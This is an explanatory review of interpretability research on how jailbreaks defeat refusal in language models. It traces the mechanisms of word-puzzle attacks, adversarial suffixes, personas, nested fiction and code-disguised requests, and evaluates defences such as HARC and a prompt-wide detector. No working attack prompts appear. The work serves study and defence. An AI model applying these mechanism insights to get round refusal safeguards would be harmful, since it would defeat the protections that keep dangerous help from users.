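The jailbreak was a word puzzle that spelled the weapon's name, followed by a request for instructions. Haiku solved the puzzle, began to comply for a sentence, and then declined to give details. The case therefore shows how a harmful answer starts and stops, but not how a model comes to write a whole one.

#### Solving the puzzle without representing the answer

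The graph suggests that Haiku wrote the weapon's name as its first word without having worked out what the user was asking about. Separate groups of features each extracted one letter and made words with that letter in the right place more likely. Their effects added up to the correct word only at the output, and nothing in the graph combined the letters into the concept of the weapon. The model also had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which is easier to explain if it was assembling letters than recalling a word it had already identified.

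At this point the refusal mechanism had very little to respond to. A few related features were active before the reply began, but they were either unspecific or at only around 2% of their strength on the plain request.

As far as the graph can be trusted, the model began to comply with this prompt because it had not represented the request as harmful. The same may be true of the requests disguised as code that Chua and colleagues studied, where the harm signal was weak before the reply and rose during it.

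#### The missing link

Once the weapon's name was in the reply, the model no longer had to assemble it from letters, yet it continued with an opening phrase that restated the request. The graphs for those words show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal, but they don't show why that path was missing. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals did respond to the weapon's name, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest activations on the plain request.

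Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model represented both the weapon and a request for instructions but had not connected the two. The features for making the weapon, which had led to refusal in the baseline, became active only after the model had paraphrased the request in its output. The attention heads had apparently not combined the two pieces of information before then.

The researchers tested this by activating one of the "making the weapon" features as soon as the weapon's name appeared. This activated the "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately. For comparison, they activated features that respond to the weapon's name in general, at a wide range of strengths. This raised the chance of an immediate refusal from almost zero to at most 6%, though it sometimes made the model refuse earlier than it otherwise would have.

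The comparison makes the result convincing because it shows that strengthening the idea of the weapon wasn't enough to trigger a refusal. However, the researchers set the "making" feature to ten times the strength it reached later in the same reply, so the experiment shows that this feature can trigger a refusal, but not that its normal activation would have done so at that point.

#### Returning to refusal

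After Haiku restated the request, its "making the weapon" features reached roughly 80% of their baseline strength. The model now represented what it was being asked to do, but it had only about a 5% chance of refusing at the next word. One word later, it backed out in some way in around 30% of continuations. Once it named the first ingredient, it almost always kept listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence.

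The chance of the model switching to a refusal rose, fell to almost nothing and rose again, following the structure of the sentence. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to stay consistent and grammatical, which competes with its tendency to refuse. Base models similarly tend to continue what they have begun.

The outcome was also very sensitive to wording. Replacing one word of the puzzle with another that has the same first letter made the model refuse with high probability right after restating the request. Both versions spell the same weapon and ask for the same thing, so this is an unusually clean example of a small prompt change altering the response. The researchers mention it only in passing and don't explain it.

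At the end of the sentence, features for harmful requests and features for starting a new sentence together promoted "However", and the model then refused. The harmful-request features got their input from the model's own restatement of the request. Another group of refusal features inhibited "However" and promoted "I", so the model had two competing ways to refuse.

The researchers then set the "new sentence" features to zero. When they held attention fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, but when they let attention change in response, it continued to comply. The new sentence therefore affects whether the model refuses, not only how it words the refusal. This effect occurs through attention, which the graph doesn't trace, so the graph plausibly explained the word "However" but missed the main reason the model switched to refusing.

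### An attempt that failed

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe an attempt they originally meant to use as a comparison. The prompt gave the weapon's name as separate letters, and Haiku refused it. They expected to find that the disguise had pushed the model towards complying, but not far enough. They present the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

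The graph showed a familiar path, in which the model put the letters together, features for the weapon became active, and these led to features for harmful requests and then to "I". But Chen and Lindsey found no features specifically for making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence. This suggested that replacing "make" with "detect" would not change the response. When they tried it, the model refused the harmless question too, wrongly implying that the user had asked how to create the weapon.

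Comparing several versions showed that the separated letters had made the model more likely to refuse:

| How the prompt gives the weapon's name | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refused | Answered |
| Word puzzle | Began to answer, then refused | Answered |
| Separate letters | Refused | Refused |

This is a success for the method, because the researchers used the graph to correctly predict how the model would respond to a new prompt. The refusals of the harmful request alone would have shown no difference between normal spelling and separate letters.

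It also limits what the first case can show. Haiku refused here without the features for making the weapon that it seemed to need before refusing in the first case, so it has more than one route to refusal even for a single weapon.

Chen and Lindsey could not find out what started this second route. One feature for the weapon promoted several "harmful request" features, but it was even more active on the normally spelled question about detection, which the model answered. When they traced the early "harmful request" features back to their other sources, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that separated letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but found no feature that would confirm this.

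#### Grammar on the side of refusal

The graphs showed more about why the model misdescribed the question. The reply began by saying that the model does not provide something, so the sentence had to name something it would refuse to provide. The model combined the weapon from the prompt with a typical harmful action, producing a refusal to help create the weapon. The same pressure to finish a sentence grammatically that had kept the model complying in the first case kept it refusing here.

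Chen and Lindsey tested this account in two ways. When they strongly suppressed the features that promote the weapon's name, the model declined to help identify or detect particular people or groups, which it also refuses to do. When they suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, the sentence ended by naming detection of the weapon, which described the question correctly but isn't something the model normally refuses. The first change removed the topic and kept the need for something objectionable, while the second did the reverse, so the results support the explanation well.

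### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows what information moves from one token to another, but not why an attention head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph shows that the model answers "B" because it attended to the "B" in the list of options, but it omits how the model picked out the option with the right year. This is a serious gap for jailbreaks, because the leading explanation of the word puzzle is that attention failed to connect two pieces of information, and adversarial suffixes also seem to work largely through attention.

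Inactive features are also missing from the graph. In the invented example of a "harmful request" feature with a threshold of 2.5, a total input of 1 leaves the feature inactive, so the graph omits it and everything that raised or lowered its input. But when a model fails to refuse, the inactive features are often the ones researchers need to explain. Researchers can address this by comparing a refused prompt with an answered one, as Lindsey and colleagues did, though they then have to choose a suitable comparison.

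Ameisen and colleagues report that Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware. They could not trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes. They think this happened because such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Adversarial suffixes are even less like ordinary text, so this kind of graph would probably be of little help in explaining them.

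Feature labels can also mislead. In the follow-up, some features seemed to be about making the weapon when the researchers looked at examples from a public dataset. When they tried more varied prompts, one of these features was just as active on usernames and code that happened to contain the weapon's name.

Each graph explains one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among those that worked. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning they show that a mechanism operates in at least one context, and say they cannot guarantee it operates elsewhere.

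### Progress since 2025

Anthropic released its tracing tools for open models in May 2025. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* that December, with transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, partly to help researchers study jailbreaks and refusal. Researchers outside the two companies can now make such graphs.

#### Attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to show why a head attends where it does. A head computes its score for a pair of positions from the activations at both. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of features at the attending position and the attended one, and $f_i$ and $f_j$ are those features' directions, then, apart from bias and error terms, the score is:

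$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j$$

The head's matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which pairs of features increase its attention. Each term in the attention score comes from one pair, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to options carrying a "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer. Error nodes again prevented them from finding out how the model had computed the feature.

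Their case studies include no jailbreaks. The method is also weak at explaining why a head did not attend to a position, which matters for the word puzzle. A head divides its attention among positions, so the explanation can require examining its scores for all the others, which researchers still have to do by hand.

Others have worked on the same gap in open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, built by a team at Fudan University, that include nodes for attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads were needed to account for 90% of the influence between features. The training makes the model easier to study but also changes it, so a jailbreak of the original might work differently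 on the new version or not at all.

#### Silent features

Swain and Dutta took on the problem of inactive features in October 2026. In Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, the central idea is that a feature can be silent for two reasons. The prompt may give it no support, or the prompt may support it while other features hold it down. They measure how strongly other features hold down a feature $f$ by adding up its negative inputs:

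$$\gamma_f = \sum_{s \,:\, w_{s \to f} < 0} |w_{s \to f}|\; \bar a_s$$

Here $\bar a_s$ is the average activation of feature $s$ over the prompt, and the sum leaves out very weak connections.

The study covered five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each, it selected 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones and switched them off one at a time. Across the models, 78% to 100% of these features turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off. The most influential feature, in Gemma-3-4B, did so in 82.5% of trials.

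An automated attacker then rewrote refused requests, for instance as fiction or technical documentation, until the model complied. In Qwen3-8B, the activation of two of the important features fell by more than half, while the suppression acting on them more than tripled. Of the ten features examined in that model, six became less active and four more active.

A rise in suppression doesn't fully explain a fall in activation, because the rewriting may also have removed some of the feature's support. To isolate the effect of suppression, Swain and Dutta left the prompt alone and amplified only the features that suppress a given safety feature:

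| Change | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressing features doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Multiplied by four | −35% | 18% |
| Multiplied by eight | −42% | 29% |
| Random features multiplied by eight | −6% | 5% |

So suppression can cause compliance without any change to the prompt. But jailbreaks increased the suppression of the most affected features roughly two- to fourfold, and amplifying suppression by that much overturned only 9% to 18% of refusals. Suppression is probably a modest part of how these jailbreaks work, unless they suppress several features at once.

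The reverse experiments support the same conclusion. Weakening the suppressing features on a jailbroken prompt rarely brought refusal back, and neither did restoring the safety feature itself. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal is spread over several features. The most influential feature in Gemma-3-4B also supports this, because it became 16% more active under attack and the model still complied.

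This work partly fills the gap by giving researchers a way to look for important features that a graph would omit, but it would not have explained the word puzzle. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, the "making the weapon" features in Haiku were inactive because attention had not brought them the necessary information, not because something suppressed them. The suppression measure also uses only direct connections between features and leaves out the attention that carries information between tokens.

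#### Graphs of jailbreaks in open models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern across jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and an attack. Only four attacks succeeded. Of four measures of how the graphs differed, one was correlated with success (0.46). It measures how much the strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph change under attack. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks reroute the model's computation around its safety mechanisms.

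The comparison can't support that conclusion. The two prompts in a pair ask for different things, such as cooking techniques and explosives, so their graphs would differ even without a jailbreak. When the researchers switched off the three features that stood out most in each successful attack, the model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. In 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, the harmless and attacking prompts had no paths in common, and the measure was zero every time.

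Their results do show how much these graphs can depend on error nodes. The substitute's predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.0014 on average with error nodes, but by 47 without them, so the features alone did not reproduce the model at all. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes a circuit whose interpretable part depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

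Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* presents graphs of individual prompts in small open models. During a successful jailbreak of Gemma-2-2B, features related to security and illegal activity were active even though the model complied. This resembles the role-play framings that leave a harm signal in place more than the start of the word puzzle, where Haiku's harm features were barely active. In many of the graphs, however, the features near the prompt had no clear connection to those that determined the output, so the graphs could show that harm-related features were present but not how they affected the response.

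Tracing circuits through a model's own neurons instead of trained features would avoid reconstruction error, because the neurons are already part of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matches verbs to their subjects. But refusal is a much harder case than verb agreement, and neurons tend to be harder to interpret than features.

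How far a single case generalises is still the most open question. Swain and Dutta tested features on many prompts but did not trace individual jailbreaks from start to finish, and Wagle and colleagues had too few successes and poorly matched pairs. Haiku's word puzzle suggests a better comparison, because changing one word made the model refuse much sooner while the spelled-out weapon and the request stayed the same. Tracing both versions with the newer attention methods could show whether the changed word helps the model connect the weapon with the request to make it. Researchers could then try to predict which other replacements would have the same effect.

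## Comparing different kinds of jailbreak

If different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, an explanation of one, such as a suffix or a word puzzle, is more likely to apply to the others. Researchers have found evidence both for a shared weakness and for several separate ones, but some of it concerns slightly different questions.

### A vector from one jailbreak that stops others

The main evidence for a shared weakness comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026). The study applied 26 types of jailbreak, including personas, style instructions and adversarial suffixes, to 352 harmful requests, using seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, 12 to 14 types worked well enough to analyse, compared with only two or three in the three Llama models.

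For each type $j$, they computed a jailbreak vector. This is the average change in a middle layer's activation, at the last token of the instruction, when the jailbreak is added to a request $x$:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{282}\sum_{x} \big[\,h(x \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(x)\,\big]$$

They then took up to 20 other successful prompts of each type and subtracted one type's vector at every token position. The success rate was 100% before the subtraction, and the table shows the average rate after it.

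| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 35% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 35% | 57% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. The vector from request-specific adversarial suffixes stopped every test prompt in both Vicuna models and in Qwen. Adding jailbreak vectors also made models answer harmful requests much more often than adding a random vector did.

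The vectors for different types of jailbreak also resemble one another, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four weaker models. They were much less similar to a vector for happiness, or to one for translating requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models. *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a forum post about the work, reports that the jailbreak vectors form clusters, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style.

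These results don't show that the jailbreaks work in the same way. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. A large enough push in that direction could restore refusal whatever the jailbreak had done, just as adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse a question about yoga. The subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

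#### The role of harm

Ball and colleagues suspected that the shared element was a weaker harm signal. They computed a harmfulness direction and found that, in most models, successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' alignment with it at the end of the instruction. However, the size of the reduction did not correspond to how often a jailbreak succeeded. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time. One persona caused a fairly small reduction in Qwen but succeeded 96% of the time.

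They then removed the harm component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction (middle column of the table). The vectors became much less effective in every model except MPT-7B, although they still worked better than random ones. (The identical figures for Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 also have identical standard deviations, so one pair is probably a copying error.) But the vectors remained almost as similar to one another as before, so much of their similarity must come from something that does little to restore refusal, perhaps the presence of extra instructions in the prompt.

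Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harm signal is a central mechanism but not the only one. However, the direction they call harmfulness may partly represent refusal. They checked the direction by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding either a harm direction or a refusal direction has this effect. If Ball and colleagues' direction does represent refusal, we would expect a vector without it to be worse at causing refusal.

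### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

A jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when this happens. They tried 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and collected ten replies to each prompt.

They suspected that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text similarly. To measure this, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts had the closest activations to each one. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, then:

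$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Each model has a million such pairs. If two models have 450,000 in common, their similarity is 450,000/1,550,000, or 0.29.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer. In a 2026 talk, Angell called the correlation between similarity and transfer loose, and said it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

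The researchers also increased the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In the largest pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks transferred better. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but imitation training can change much more than the measured similarity. A listener at the talk pointed out that refusal training might greatly change what a model refuses while barely changing how it represents harmless prompts. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist and said that similarity may be a proxy for some other cause.

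When a jailbreak transfers, it shows that two models are vulnerable to the same prompt, but not whether different prompts exploit the same vulnerability in one model, which is the point in dispute. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of the work, found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. This bears on the dispute because personas may exploit something that models have in common, while ciphers may exploit quirks of particular models.

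A simpler explanation for the ciphers is that some models can't read them. In an example from Angell's talk, a model misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave generic, harmless advice. The form of the input may also affect transfer in other ways. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) proposes that text jailbreaks transfer readily because text enters models in a shared form, while image jailbreaks often don't because each model converts images in its own way.

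### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, a probe that had learned to recognise successful ones should also work on a new kind. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and report a total of 10,800 attempts. (The methods account for 10,500, so the other 300 are presumably the original requests.)

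They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Half of the attempts in the data succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the training data included every jailbreak method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in two Llama models and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% of the time in Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

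The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Accuracy was often worse than guessing. The average was typically under 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. Predictions were consistently better for Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having had no safety fine-tuning. More flexible probes, which can detect complicated patterns, didn't solve the problem in the other models.

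Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. That may be true, but the probes could also have failed on new methods because they had learned to recognise which method produced a prompt, without detecting anything about why it worked. Recognising the method could be enough to make good predictions, because success rates varied widely between methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median was 4% and the highest about 40%. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all the methods shared a mechanism. Testing whether a probe can separate successes from failures within a single method would help to rule this out.

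The result is also compatible with the jailbreak vectors, because Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken prompts with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If both successful and failed attempts weaken the refusal signal, the weakening will appear in every jailbreak vector but may not help a probe predict success.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

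In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Shubham Kumar and Narendra Ahuja argue that different jailbreak strategies may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and that a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. They therefore developed LOCA, a method that explains a single jailbreak's success by finding a few changes inside the model that would have made it refuse.

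LOCA starts with a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. It pairs each token in the jailbreak version with one in the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request so that the lengths match. Each candidate change then adjusts the activation at one token, along the direction of one feature, to match the plain request.

Trying every possible change would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effects. Let $D$ measure how far the jailbroken model's predictions for the first token of the reply are from those for the plain request. For token $i$ and feature direction $v$, the estimated change in $D$ is:

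$$\Delta D \approx \big(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i^{\text{jailbreak}}) \cdot v\big)$$

The first factor is how quickly $D$ changes as the activation moves along $v$, and the second is how far the activation would move. If the factors are −0.5 and 2, the change should reduce $D$ by about 1. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

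In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored the first token of the refusal after an average of 6 to 8 changes in the early layers. It needed about 9 to 12 in Qwen3-8B and two Gemma models. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted for this task, usually failed even after 20 changes. These methods averaged effects over all tokens and chose every change at the start, so they couldn't account for how one change affects the next. When the researchers gave LOCA the same limitations, it performed worse.

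To check the first-token measure, the researchers also graded full replies to 50 Llama prompts after 20 changes. LOCA still prevented harmful answers more often than the other methods.

#### What a small set of changes explains

One explanation concerns a role-play framing that made Llama answer a request about illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal: strengthening a feature for harmful requests at the marker just before the reply, and weakening a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the framing had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

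The explanation at layer 3 was much harder to understand. It needed five changes, some to features for text about newsletters and chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, yet it completed the model's return to refusing. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

A more general reason for caution is that LOCA could choose from over 75 million possible changes, because the prompt had more than 600 tokens and the dictionary more than 125,000 features. A search that large may find a few changes that restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did. Pairing the tokens of the two requests at random worked about as well as pairing them in order, which suggests that the details of the plain request matter less than expected. The researchers suspect that most of the plain request's tokens carry similar information about safety.

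LOCA therefore shows that a small change can restore refusal on a particular prompt, but not that different jailbreaks have different causes, which was the idea behind the method. The researchers could test this idea by checking whether the changes that restore refusal for one kind of jailbreak also work for another. Across prompts, the most useful changes were mostly at the request's tokens in early layers and shifted towards the markers before the reply in the middle layers. This would make sense if information from different parts of the prompt comes together at those markers.

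### Different effects on refusal and agreement

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven jailbreak methods in five Llama and Vicuna models. It is a later version of *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), with the same authors, main findings, and numbers of methods and models, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The later version makes more careful claims about what its probes can show.

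The researchers trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied them to jailbreaks. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless. In the last ten or so layers, they still classified some as harmless but now classified others as harmful.

They also looked for attention heads that favour refusal words or agreeable words. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table compares the refusal head's activity under five of the attacks with its normal activity on harmful requests, and the agreement head's activity with its normal activity on harmless requests.

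| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Request rewritten as code | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Template altered by repeated mutation | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Prompt evolved by a genetic search | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The jailbreaks affected the two heads differently, although He and colleagues summarise these results by saying that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and enhance agreement. The suffix left the refusal head at full strength and activated the agreement head. The mutated template weakened the refusal head but had little effect on the agreement head. Nested fiction weakened the refusal head and activated the agreement head. The averages may include failed attempts, and other heads matter too, but these results are some of the most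 direct evidence that jailbreaks can work in different ways within the same model.

The suffix result does not necessarily contradict the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a suffix weakened the refusal signal, because they studied a different model and measured a direction in the residual stream rather than a single head. The suffix result fits better with the work by Deng and colleagues, in which compliance depended on a competition between refusing and continuing.

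He and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that shifted the heads more towards agreement tended to score as more harmless on the probes, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers used the probes' directions to choose the words for scoring the heads, and the heads add their output to the same residual stream that the probes read.

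#### Jailbreaks that begin with a refusal

The researchers then tracked the refusal head's activity and the probe score through whole replies. With nested fiction, both stayed similar to their values for a harmless request throughout. With a genetically evolved prompt, the refusal head was active at first and the model began by apologising. The head then became less active, and the model gave the harmful answer.

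In the second case, the model begins by refusing, so its first words give no sign that the jailbreak will succeed. A method like LOCA, which tries to restore the first word of a refusal, would have little to correct. An explanation would have to show why the refusal ended, whereas the usual question is why an answer continues once it has begun. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting harmful text into a refusal can redirect the reply. This may be relevant, but here the model changed course without any inserted text.

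### Where different routes could meet

One way to reconcile these findings is that jailbreaks start in different ways but eventually affect the same signal. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is higher than its agreement score:

| Invented prompt | Refusal score | Agreement score | Response | Response after adding 5 to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 2 | Refuses | Refuses |
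| Request disguised as code | 1 | 3 | Answers | Refuses |
| Request with a suffix | 8 | 10 | Answers | Refuses |

The disguise works by keeping the refusal score low, while the suffix works by raising the agreement score. Adding 5 to the refusal score stops both, so one vector can block jailbreaks with different causes, as Ball and colleagues found. A probe trained only on disguised requests might learn that a low refusal score means success. It would then wrongly predict that the suffix will fail, the kind of error Kirch and colleagues observed.

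But all jailbreaks that make the model start by agreeing must eventually have the same effect, which is to make an agreeable first word more likely. A shared signal explains something only if the jailbreaks produce it earlier in the model's computation. Some evidence suggests that many do. In Qwen, jailbreak vectors worked best in the middle layers. In Ball and colleagues' study of suffix transfer, the push away from the refusal direction before the reply was usually the best predictor of success. Role-play framings also weaken the refusal signal at that position, even when information about harm remains in the tokens of the request.

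Jailbreaks probably do not all work through the refusal signal. Chua and colleagues found reworded requests that models answered even though the signal was present. In the jailbreaks where the reply begins with a refusal, whatever overcomes the refusal seems to act only after the reply has started.

A more precise version of the vector experiment could show how many jailbreaks depend on this signal. Ball and colleagues scaled all their vectors to the same length, so they may have added more refusal than a particular jailbreak had removed. Researchers could instead restore the signal on each prompt to exactly the level it had for the plain request. Any jailbreak that still worked would need a different explanation.

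## Trials of defences built on these findings

If an explanation of jailbreaks identifies the real cause, a repair aimed at that cause should work better than generic safety training and also stop jailbreaks the developers did not have in mind. Qi and colleagues' training remedy met this standard only partly, because it worked much better against prefilled openings than against suffixes. Two defences from 2026 allow further tests. One trains models to represent harm and refusal together, and the other detects jailbreaks from activations throughout the prompt.

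### Training harm and refusal to go together

In the successful jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues examined, the harm signal, the refusal signal or both were weak before the model replied. Their July 2026 method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), aims to train models to activate both signals for every harmful request. They reasoned that an attacker would then have to suppress both.

HARC measures two cosine similarities on each harmful request. One, $c_{\text{harm}}$, compares the activation at the end of the request with the harm direction. The other, $c_{\text{ref}}$, compares the activation at the end of the prompt with the refusal direction. Training penalises the model when either is below 0.5:

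$$L = \max(0,\; 0.5 - c_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - c_{\text{ref}})$$

If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. On harmless requests, the penalty applies to any similarity above zero. HARC applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the harm signal sometimes appears only once the model is writing. It also trains the model on ordinary refusals and keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

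This penalty strengthens the harm and refusal signals separately, so despite the method's name, a model could satisfy it without learning any new connection between them. But the harm and refusal directions did become more alike in the layers that Chua and colleagues trained. A more direct test would add the harm direction to harmless requests before and after training, and check whether the model refuses more readily afterwards.

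#### Results on new attacks

The researchers tested HARC on four kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data, which were rewording, persuasion, nested fictional scenes and requests disguised as code. A language model graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this an attack success rate, but it measures the average harm of the replies rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. For example, a model that answered every request with a vague warning, graded 2, would score 0.25.

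HARC lowered the average score from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B. The analysis that inspired HARC had already included rewording and code, so persuasion and nested fiction are better tests of the method. With HARC, scores on those two were between 0.01 and 0.04.

The next table compares HARC with more generic training. It averages the scores for rewording, persuasion and code, and gives the share of requests that each model refused on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming.

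| Training | Llama, harm score | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, harm score | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples, harmless behaviour preserved | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.08 | 48.8% | 0.38 | 16.5% |
| HARC | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because it is HARC without the penalties on the two signals. That training alone achieved about 70% of HARC's improvement in Llama and half in Qwen. The penalties account for the rest, and also reduced refusals of harmless requests. In Llama, preference optimisation resisted the attacks better than HARC, but the model then refused almost half of the harmless requests. HARC distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

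In two larger models, HARC lowered the average harm score across all four attacks from 0.62 to 0.06 (Llama-3.1-70B) and from 0.52 to 0.15 (Qwen2.5-72B). Refusals of harmless requests increased more than in smaller models. On XSTest, they rose from 4.8% to 6.5% in the Llama model and from 0.4% to 3.5% in the Qwen model. On a second set of harmless requests, they rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in the Llama model and from 2.7% to 14.8% in the Qwen model. Chua and colleagues describe these rates as close to the original ones, which understates the increase in the Qwen model.

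The trials of HARC did not include adversarial suffixes or prefilled openings, the attacks that leave the request itself unchanged. They also did not include attackers who know how HARC works. Further training on harmful examples undid HARC about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training.

### A detector that reads the whole prompt

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, from May 2026, starts by investigating where in the prompt refusal arises. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one harmful word, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake. They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one token position and three neighbouring layers, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless question.

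In Qwen2.5-3B, copying worked at the harmful word itself, which is unsurprising because this is nearly the same as putting that word in the prompt. It also worked at the next token, mainly in the middle layers. The effect was weaker at later tokens and partly recovered at the end of the prompt. The researchers found a similar pattern across 40 pairs, with copying working in deeper layers at later tokens.

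They then used 160 pairs to compare the token after the harmful word with the final token. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying at the best layers caused refusal in over 60% of cases at the earlier token and about 30% at the final one. When they copied six neighbouring tokens at once, the final position did slightly better. They attribute this to the prompts being short, so the six tokens often included those near the harmful word.

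The researchers call the pattern a "refusal trajectory", but the copied activations may carry information about the bomb rather than a decision to refuse. Later layers could then use that information to produce a refusal. In the bomb example, the token after the harmful word is the question mark that ends the request, and Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at the end of the request. The experiment does show that a detector should check tokens before the final one.

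#### How the detector works

The detector, SALO, reads activations at every token across 11 middle layers. A small trained network scans them in patches three layers deep and two, three or five tokens wide, and keeps the strongest response to each pattern it has learned. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

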